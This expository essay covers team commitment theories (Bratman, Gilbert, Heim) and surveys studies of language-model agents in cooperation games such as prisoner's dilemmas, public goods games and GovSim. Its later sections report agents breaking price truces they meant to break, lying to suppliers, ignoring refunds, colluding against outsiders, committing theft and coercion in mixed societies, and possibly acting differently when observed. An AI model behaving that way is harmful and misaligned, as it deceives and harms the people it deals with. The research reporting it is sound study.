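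Some teams also work with far less shared knowledge than the joint-intention model requires. In *A Tuning Machine for Cooperative Problem Solving*, Dunin-Kȩplicz and Verbrugge contrast two teams. In one, researchers openly plan a proof together. In the other, a leader tells each spy only what that spy needs to know. The spies may not know the goal or who else is involved, so they couldn't tell their partners that the goal was hopeless. Dunin-Kȩplicz and Verbrugge build a group's commitment from a collective intention, a plan and promises between pairs of members, and let the designer adjust how much each member knows about all three. The researchers can correct one another's mistakes, whereas the spies depend heavily on their leader's plan but can reveal less if caught.

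### Whether one member can leave

Suppose two robots from different firms are carrying a wardrobe upstairs when one of them is offered a better-paid job. The task is neither finished nor hopeless. If the robots had a joint persistent goal, the one with the offer would stay, because it would keep the goal until one of the agreed conditions held. If it leaves, the theory of joint persistent goals implies that the robots never had such a goal, but doesn't explain what the robot that left owes its partner.

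Michael Bratman builds shared intention out of individual intentions, without adding a new kind of mental state. In simplified form, two people share an intention to paint a house if each intends that they paint it, each intends to do this through the other's intention and through plans that fit together, and both know all this. If one plans to paint the whole house red and the other blue, they still have to settle the colour. If either gives up the intention, the shared intention ends. Bratman accepts that partners usually have obligations to each other, because they have made promises or encouraged each other to rely on them. He thinks these obligations come from ordinary morality and are not part of the shared intention itself.

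Margaret Gilbert thinks obligation is part of acting together. If two people are walking together and one draws ahead without a word, the other is entitled to object. In her view, they have jointly committed themselves to walking as a body, and unless they have a special understanding, neither can cancel the commitment alone.

Heim (2015), in *Commitments in Groups and Commitments of Groups*, gives examples that support Gilbert's view. Four friends watching television agree to go to the shop when the programme ends. If nobody gets up, the group has failed, but no one in particular had a duty to move first. If three get up and the fourth stays on the sofa, the fourth has failed the others. Heim argues that a list of individual commitments doesn't explain this difference.

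He also considers friends who order a pizza together. Suppose it costs 20 and four friends share it equally. In Singh's notation for commitments, their debts would be:

C(group, restaurant, the restaurant serves the pizza, the group pays 20)

C(each friend, the other friends, the restaurant serves the pizza, the friend pays 5)

The individual payments add up to the bill, but each friend owes a share to the other friends, while the group owes the whole bill to the restaurant. If one friend pays only 3, the others can complain, but the waiter can't as long as the restaurant gets its 20.

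Heim's conclusion that no friend has an individual commitment to the restaurant seems too strong. If three of them ran off without paying, the waiter would surely ask the fourth for the whole 20, and few people would think that paying 5 was enough. Someone who prefers Bratman's approach could say that each friend owes the restaurant a guarantee that someone will pay. This would explain the waiter's demand without treating the group as a separate debtor, although it doesn't show that the group owes nothing.

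For a designer, the choice affects how the robots can leave a joint task:

| | Bratman's shared intention | Gilbert's joint commitment |
|---|---|---|
| What the designer adds | Intentions about the joint task, and plans that fit together | A shared record that the robots can delete only by agreement |
| What a robot does when it wants to leave | Drops its intention, unless a separate promise stops it | Asks its partner to release it |
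| What can go wrong | It leaves its partner with the wardrobe | Its partner refuses to release it from a bad project |

Bratman's account of shared intention suits a fleet with one owner, who can reassign the robots as needed. Robots from different firms need something more like Gilbert's account, or Bratman's with explicit promises. Either way, a robot whose battery overheats while it is helping to carry a wardrobe should put the wardrobe down safely without waiting for permission, and then explain why.

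### Roles that change what an agent believes and wants

Groups often assign duties to roles, such as scout or team leader, before they know who will fill them. Panzarasa and colleagues model a role as a set of beliefs, goals and intentions that an agent may adopt when it takes on the role. These needn't replace the agent's own attitudes. In their example, a manager prefers a relaxed, participative style but has a role that calls for a more formal one.

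When an agent acquires attitudes socially, the model requires all its beliefs, old and new, to be consistent with one another. The same holds for its goals and for its intentions, both of which must also be compatible with its beliefs. Desires may conflict, so the manager can still want to be informal while intending to be formal. The agent can choose whether to adopt an optional attitude, but it must adopt a mandatory one and give up or change whatever conflicts with it. Panzarasa and colleagues do not specify how the agent should rank competing influences, which is the hard part when two roles make incompatible demands.

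Roles can also save an agent from having to know everything itself. In one example, Fred and Ann are a two-person delivery team. Fred does the lifting and Ann drives. Fred believes there is a schedule for the day because he believes Ann has it. He doesn't need to memorise it, since he can ask her.

Their experiment simulated sales of a private company's shares. A selling agent could approach small investors, a large investor who might take control of the company, or both. The researchers varied the order of the offers and how far the seller would depart from its ideal price. When the seller was inflexible, approaching the two kinds of investor one after the other worked badly, perhaps because the first sale raised its expectations for the second. An inflexible seller could earn more, though, if it sold to the small investors first and then justified its price to the large investor with details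 of that sale. When the seller was more flexible, selling everything to small investors at one price worked worst.

Panzarasa and colleagues call these results preliminary. The agents had the same roles throughout, so the experiment is evidence about how the order of the offers and the information the seller shared affected the results. It doesn't test whether giving agents role-based beliefs and goals makes a group work better.

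### Three robots and two questions

A group whose members have taken on their roles still needs a way to reach decisions. *The Dynamics of Intention in Collaborative Activity* argues that group activity differs most from individual activity in how decisions are made, because responsibility for them is spread among several agents.

Majority voting seems a natural solution, but it can lead a group to contradict itself. Suppose three delivery robots agree that their fleet should use the park if and only if the path is dry and the gate is open. They vote as follows:

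| | Is the path dry? | Is the gate open? | Should we use the park? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Robot B | Yes | No | No |
| Robot C | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

Each robot is consistent, but the fleet accepts both conditions for using the park and then decides against using it. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit call this a discursive dilemma. In 2002 they proved that changing the voting rule won't generally remove it. For connected questions like these, no procedure can always give complete and consistent answers if it lets each voter give any consistent set of answers, treats all voters alike and decides every question by applying the same rule to the votes on that question.

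So the group has to give something up. It could let one robot decide, or it could vote only on the two conditions and derive the decision from the result. It could also vote only on the decision and ignore the conditions. Suppose each robot has an independent 0.8 chance of being right about each condition. The chance of the right decision is then:

| What is true | One robot alone | Vote on the conditions | Vote on the decision |
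|---|---|---|---|
| Path dry and gate open | 64% | 80% | 70% |
| Only one of these | 84% | 91% | 93% |
| Neither | 96% | 98.9% | 99.5% |

Compared with voting on the decision, voting on the conditions makes the fleet more likely to use the park when it can, but also slightly more likely to go there by mistake. The better procedure depends on whether it is worse to miss a chance to use the park or to go there by mistake.

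A fleet that votes on the conditions can also give reasons for its decision. If someone objects that the path is wet, the fleet can check the path and vote again. But the procedure sends all three robots into the park when two think they should take the road. Robot B could prevent this by falsely voting that the path is wet. If it reasons as a member of the fleet, it should report its honest judgement and then go with the others. Pollock's agent, which Hitchcock called unsocial, would do this only if it expected to prefer the result.

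### Those outside the group

Team reasoning can make a group more effective at harming others. Suppose the two firms setting prices face the same payoffs as the players in the snow game. If they reason as a team, they will keep prices high and gain 4 between them. If this costs their customers 8, a team that included the customers would choose competition, because high prices would leave it 4 worse off overall. Agents can use team reasoning to find the best choice for a given group, but not to determine who should belong to it.

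The duties of membership don't solve this problem either, because members owe them only to each other. A member of a convoy has to tell its partners when their goal is hopeless, but it doesn't have to tell a pedestrian that the convoy is coming.

A member can sometimes protect outsiders by reporting what the group is doing. Heim discusses whistleblowers such as Edward Snowden, who passed US government secrets to journalists. He thinks they generally deserve admiration, but also that they put themselves outside the group and break its norms, even when they are right to do so. John Kerry, then US Secretary of State, appealed to those norms when he said that a patriot would have stayed to make his case to the American people.

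Before the robots form a team, their firms could agree that any member may refuse an impermissible plan and report it to an outside authority. A robot that did so would break no commitment to its partners, so a designer wouldn't have to treat the report as disloyalty. The designer would still need a standard of what is permissible, as with Hitchcock's scheme for a single agent, and the robot would have to know the plan. In a team organised like the spies, only the leader might know enough to object, so someone outside the team would have to check the leader's plan.

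## How language-model agents behave when interests conflict

Researchers have had language models play the snow game, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and many similar games. Nobody built these models to follow a particular theory of practical reasoning, so their play is some evidence of which theories describe them and whether repairs that work on paper also work in practice.

### One game, very different players

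In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models on 38 games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the prompt gave the rules, the payoffs, the moves so far and the total number of rounds, which was ten. The model then chose between two options labelled with arbitrary letters. The table shows how often three of the models cooperated in this game and related ones.

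| Model | Overall | After the other cooperated | After the other defected | In the last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 92.8% | 4.5% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2% | 77.5% | 2.8% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% | Below 2.7% |

GPT-5 Nano does roughly what Pollock's rule recommends for a single meeting, even when nine more will follow. Gemini 3 Pro often cooperates until it can defect without losing anything later. If it had applied backward induction fully, it would have defected from the start. Claude Opus 4.6 plays something close to tit for tat.

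Because Opus often cooperates in the last round, Affonso suggests that it may treat cooperation as a value in itself, though he can't rule out that it doesn't apply backward induction. Its responses are also consistent with ignoring the round number. A player that did so, with the same response rates as Opus, would cooperate 57% of the time in the last round if 59% of its opponents had cooperated in the ninth.

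The overall rates aren't strictly comparable. Affonso tested Opus and eight other frontier models only against fixed strategies such as tit for tat, once per combination, whereas GPT-5 Nano and the other smaller models also played one another. A model that returns cooperation will have a higher overall rate against partners that offer it. The response rates are a fairer comparison, and they still differ enormously.

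Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, got very different behaviour from similar models. They told six models to maximise their own points in four one-shot dilemmas and ran each match-up three times. The newer models defected almost every time, while the oldest, GPT-4o, cooperated about half the time in most of the games. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently defected here, although it had cooperated about 70% of the time in Affonso's repeated games.

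The two studies differ in the instruction and the number of rounds, so comparing them can't show which accounts for their different results. But telling a model to maximise its own points gives it an individualist's aim. If it then defects in a one-shot game, it has followed its instructions, and its choice is weak evidence of what it would do without them.

### The public goods game

In a public goods game, each member of a group decides how much to pay into a common pot. The pot grows by a fixed factor, and every member receives an equal share, including those who paid nothing:

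payoff = (e − c) + αC/N

Here e is what the agent starts with, c is its contribution, C is the total contribution, α is the factor and N is the group size.

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave seven agents 20 tokens each per round and set α, the multiplier on contributions, at 1.6. When all seven are in one group, each contributed token adds 1.6 to the group's total but returns only 1.6/7, or about 0.23, to the agent that contributed it.

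| | Agent pays in 20 | Agent keeps 20 |
|---|---|---|
| **The other six pay in 20 each** | 32 | 47.4 |
| **The other six keep theirs** | 4.6 | 20 |

An agent gains 15.4 by keeping its tokens, whatever the others do. But if all seven keep theirs, each ends up with 20 instead of 32.

The agents played 15 rounds without communicating, and the prompts set them no goal. In each round they could join a group with sanctions or one without. Members of the group with sanctions received another 20 tokens, and could spend a token to add 1 to another member's payoff or subtract 3 from it. If each of the other six members spent one token on punishing a free-rider, the free-rider would lose 18, more than the 15.4 it gained by free-riding. But each of the six would be better off leaving the punishment to the others.

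| Model | Average contribution | Contributions of 5 or less | Joined the group with sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 99.6% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 97.5% |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 0% | 100% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69.3% | 28% |

These figures are averages over five runs. The bottom two rows show models that OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering. In the experiment that inspired this one, people contributed 18.3 on average.

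Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found that models that chose the group with sanctions more often generally earned more. This doesn't show that the sanctions made them cooperate, because the agents chose their own groups. The o3-mini agents always chose the group with sanctions and still contributed little more than half their tokens. When using sanctions, people punished more than they rewarded, while every model rewarded more than it punished, and GPT-4o hardly punished at all.

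### Whether reasoning makes models selfish

Li and Shirado (2025) tested the effect of reasoning on cooperation in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*. In their one-shot public goods game, four players could each keep 100 points or contribute them to a pot that doubled. GPT-4o contributed 96% of the time when it answered at once, but only 33% when it had to write out 15 steps of reasoning first.

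Another experiment in the same study used a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player could keep 100 points or give them up so that its partner received 200. Each model played 100 times.

| Model without extended reasoning | Cooperated | Counterpart with reasoning | Cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95 | o1 | 16 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 96 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3 | DeepSeek-R1 | 0 |
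| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100 | The same model, thinking at length | 96 |

When the public goods game lasted ten rounds, groups of four GPT-4o agents earned 3,932 points on average and groups of four o1 agents earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding on it, but groups with more o1 agents earned less overall.

In a game played once, defecting is the correct choice for a player who counts only its own points, and o1 usually defected. Reasoning helped it work out what follows from counting only its own points. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet hardly changed its choices when it reasoned, so reasoning doesn't by itself determine whose points a model counts. Models can also defect without reasoning. Tewolde and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash defected whether its reasoning was switched on or off.

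An agent that is good at working out its own interest should do better when cooperation serves that interest. GPT-4o cooperated more than the other models in the one-shot dilemmas, but it earned the least of the six when Tewolde and colleagues let players hand their decisions to a mediator. The researchers saw GPT-4o recognise that one option was better and then choose at random to "stay unpredictable". Some of its cooperation in the one-shot dilemmas may therefore have been chance, since a player that tossed a coin would cooperate half the time.

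### Messages and broken promises

A non-binding message shouldn't change what a selfish player does in a one-shot snowdrift game. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, tested such messages in repeated play. They used four small open models and four games that arranged the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 differently. Some of the 19,200 pairs could exchange one sentence before each of ten rounds. Depending on the game, messages raised the rate at which both players cooperated by 26 to 30 percentage points and the average payoff by 0.4 to 1.0 per round.

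Messages also made the agents more consistent. Agents changed their choice between rounds 64% of the time without messages and 19% of the time with them. Qwen 2.5 7B changed its choice after every round in 91.5% of its runs without messages. It did this even in a game where cooperating is always better for the player, so it can't have been working out its best choice from the payoffs. The messages may have helped partly by breaking this habit, without making either agent trust the other.

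Agents sometimes break their promises. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), a Qwen model contributed nothing when it could not communicate. In the wider experiments, it made 143 explicit promises to contribute and broke 13% of them, far more than any other model. It kept the rest, though some of the groups had a manager who could enforce contributions.

More capable models have broken agreements on purpose. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, had Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 run competing vending machines for a simulated year. It asked them to maximise profit and outperform one another. According to Dagens' *An AI was put in charge of a simple vending machine*, GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded the others to accept a minimum price of $2.15 and then charged $2.14. Claude Opus 5 broke 11 price agreements, including truces it had proposed intending to break them,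 and won the simulation.

Customers gain when such agreements break down, as with the two price-fixing firms. But Opus 5 also ignored valid refund requests and lied to its suppliers, so it was hardly acting in the customers' interest.

Agents that cooperate with one another may do so against others. *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (2025) reports that competition between groups can increase cooperation within each group. The evaluation organisation METR investigated the Hugging Face incident in August 2026. An Arabic-language i24NEWS article describes how agents in that incident communicated and coordinated with one another while harming outsiders.

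### Contracts, mediators and reputations

Tewolde and colleagues also added arrangements that can make cooperation individually rational. One was a contract under which players pay each other depending on what they do. In the snow game, two robots could agree that if only one clears the snow, the other must pay it 2.5. A robot that leaves the snow to its partner then gets 5 − 2.5 = 2.5, less than the 3 it would get by clearing it too. A robot that clears the snow alone gets 2.5 instead of 0, more than the 1 it would get if neither cleared it. Each robot therefore does better by clearing the snow, whatever the other does. Unlike the earlier penalty for breaking a commitment, this payment also compensates the victim.

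Another arrangement was a mediator that chooses a move for any player that delegates its decision. In the snow game, the mediator could have both robots clear the snow if both delegate, and have the delegating robot leave the snow if only one does. A robot then never does worse by delegating than by choosing on its own to leave the snow. The mediator works much like the programs that cooperate only with suitable partners.

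The agents proposed the contracts and mediators themselves and voted on which to use. The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the six models achieved on average across the four games.

| Arrangement | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| New partner each round, with records of the partner and the partner's past partners | 23% |
| New partner each round, with the partner's own record | 32% |
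| Same partner each round | 59% |
| Mediator | 70% |
| Contract | 80% |

The models' written reasons for their choices mostly referred to their own payoffs and the strategic equilibrium, which are grounds for cooperating that an individualist could accept. Tewolde and colleagues then simulated users switching to whichever models earned more. The switching brought the share close to 100% with contracts, mediators or a fixed partner. Without any of these arrangements, the share fell to 2% because users abandoned the more cooperative models.

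The results for reputation are harder to explain as self-interest. The Prisoner's Dilemma had payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, so the formula for repeated meetings implies that self-interested agents can sustain cooperation if the chance of another round is at least (3 − 2)/(3 − 1) = 0.5. The chance was 0.8, yet reputation worked better when the researchers lowered it. Reputation also worked better when the agents knew less about their partners' past, although in theory the extra information helps an agent tell a cheat from someone who was punishing a cheat.

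### What would happen if everyone did the same?

GovSim, which Piatti and colleagues introduced in 2024, tests whether agents can share a resource without exhausting it. *Theory of Scene* (2026) describes a typical version in which agents fish for up to 12 rounds from a lake that holds at most 100 fish, and the remaining stock doubles after each round, up to that limit. If five agents each take 10 fish per round, the remaining 50 become 100 again and each agent could catch 120 over 12 rounds, but if each takes 20, they empty the lake in the first round.

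According to *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), only a small fraction of the models in the original study sustained the resource, mostly because the others failed to work out the long-term effects of their harvests. In *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 lasted the full 12 months, while GPT-4o-mini and all the Llama models usually emptied the lake within two months.

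One remedy is a hint asking each agent to consider what would happen if all the others took as much as it plans to take. The hint sounds like a moral principle, but it also gives the agent a forecast. An agent about to take 20 fish learns that the lake would be empty, which could change its mind even if it cares only about its own catch. In the one-shot snow game, a selfish robot would learn nothing new from the hint, because it already knows that both get 1 if both leave the snow. So success with the hint in GovSim isn't good evidence that a model will follow universal rules at its own expense. In the reproduction, the Llama-2 models and Qwen-2.5-7B did no better with the hint than without it.

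Newer agents can also make their own rules. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents wrote laws for a shared fishery as short computer programs and voted on them. In the harshest version, fishing alone couldn't support all five. The agents wrote laws that would have saved the group, including some that removed members, but voted those laws down. Extended reasoning partly prevented this, as did giving the group a reserve at the start.

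Rejecting a law may not always have been a mistake. Gloor thought the courier cooperative wronged a member by excluding them to make more deliveries, and an agent could likewise refuse to expel a colleague because expulsion would wrong them. Survival rates don't show whether an agent refused for that reason or because it didn't understand the danger.

Similarity can also be a reason to cooperate. According to the argument for superrationality, an agent should cooperate if its partner is likely enough to make the same choice. Such an agent would need less similarity to cooperate when cooperating helped its partner more, but tripling all the payoffs would not change how much it needed. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) found both patterns in models that were told how similar their partners were.

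An agent that cared more about similar partners would show the same patterns. Suppose cooperating lowers its own payoff by c and raises its partner's by b. If it gives the partner's payoff a weight w, it cooperates when w is above c/b. That threshold also falls when b rises and stays the same when all the payoffs triple. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter could tell the agent that a very similar partner has already moved. The partner's choice could then no longer depend on the agent's, so a superrational agent would lose its reason to cooperate, while an agent that cared about its partner would still have one.

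Models also have trouble when their interests mostly agree. Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, found that GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did well in games that rewarded self-interest but poorly in games that required coordination. Tewolde and colleagues saw some of the same trouble in a stag hunt, where two players do best by hunting a stag together, but a player that tries it alone gets less than it would by hunting something smaller. GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o regularly failed to choose the stag. A team reasoner that expected its partner to reason the same way would choose it easily.

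### Agents that write programs for each other to read

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had agents submit programs that played ten rounds of a game with the snow game's payoffs. Each program could read its opponent's code before moving. The agents then saw what had happened, read each other's programs and wrote new ones. Each run repeated this process ten times.

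This requires understanding a strategy from its code. In a separate test, models read 239 programs and predicted whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right about 88% of the time and did nearly as well when the researchers replaced all the meaningful names in the code.

They ran the games with the model Kimi K2, ten times for each pairing of three goals. Some agents had only to maximise their payoff, some had to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some were told to deceive where it helped. Only the deceptive agents used feints, but they did not do substantially better than their opponents. The agents that had to play fair relied heavily on countermeasures in their programs. This supports the idea that readable programs make deception less profitable, but because the same model played both sides,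 it doesn't show how well a stronger model could deceive a weaker one.

### What a choice in a game can reveal

The Prisoner's Dilemma appears in many textbooks, so a model may be recalling an answer instead of working one out. *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025) attributes earlier findings of consistent cooperation to models' likely familiarity with such games. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that familiarity also helps explain why their models did best in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Leaving out the game's name, as Lorè and colleagues did, does not prevent a model from recognising the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0.

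A model may also behave differently when it knows researchers are watching. Li and Shirado opened every game with "You are participating in a study." The points in these games buy nothing, so the results may not carry over to an agent that spends its owner's money. Li and Shirado found that o1 cooperated somewhat more when it started with more points, so the size of the stakes can matter even in a game.

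Small changes in presentation can alter the results too. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* found no qualitative difference after multiplying all payoffs by 3 or 10, but *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) reports that such changes do affect cooperation. The number of past rounds shown also matters for some models. In one dilemma in *The Memory Curse* (2026), GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 99% of the time when shown one past round and 25% when shown 80, while Gemma-3-12B cooperated 100% of the time in both cases.

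Perfect cooperation may not involve any weighing of reasons. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) tested five models in a game where a group risks a shared loss unless its members contribute enough money. Most of the models contributed about their fair share even when there was no risk of loss. They may have been following a norm of fairness, as Leibo and colleagues' account of appropriate behaviour would suggest, or repeating a habit from training, and the contributions alone don't show which.

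A change in an agent's behaviour is more informative when only one of its reasons for acting has changed. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54% of the time through the ninth round and never in the tenth, which was the last. This drop is better evidence of strategic reasoning than its overall cooperation rate, because the main change was that its partner could no longer retaliate. But a model that had only learned from textbooks that players defect in the last round would do the same.

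An agent's behaviour can also depend on which other agents it interacts with. Emergence AI, a company in New York, simulated five societies of ten agents each. *Grok-powered AI society collapsed in 4 days in experiment by Emergence AI* (Donmez, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents committed no crimes when they lived only with one another, but turned to theft and coercion in a society of mixed models. There was only one society of each kind, so chance may explain some of the difference. But Affonso found that the same model cooperated 92% of the time after its partner cooperated and 4% after its partner defected. An agent like that could seem peaceful if developers tested it only with copies of itself.
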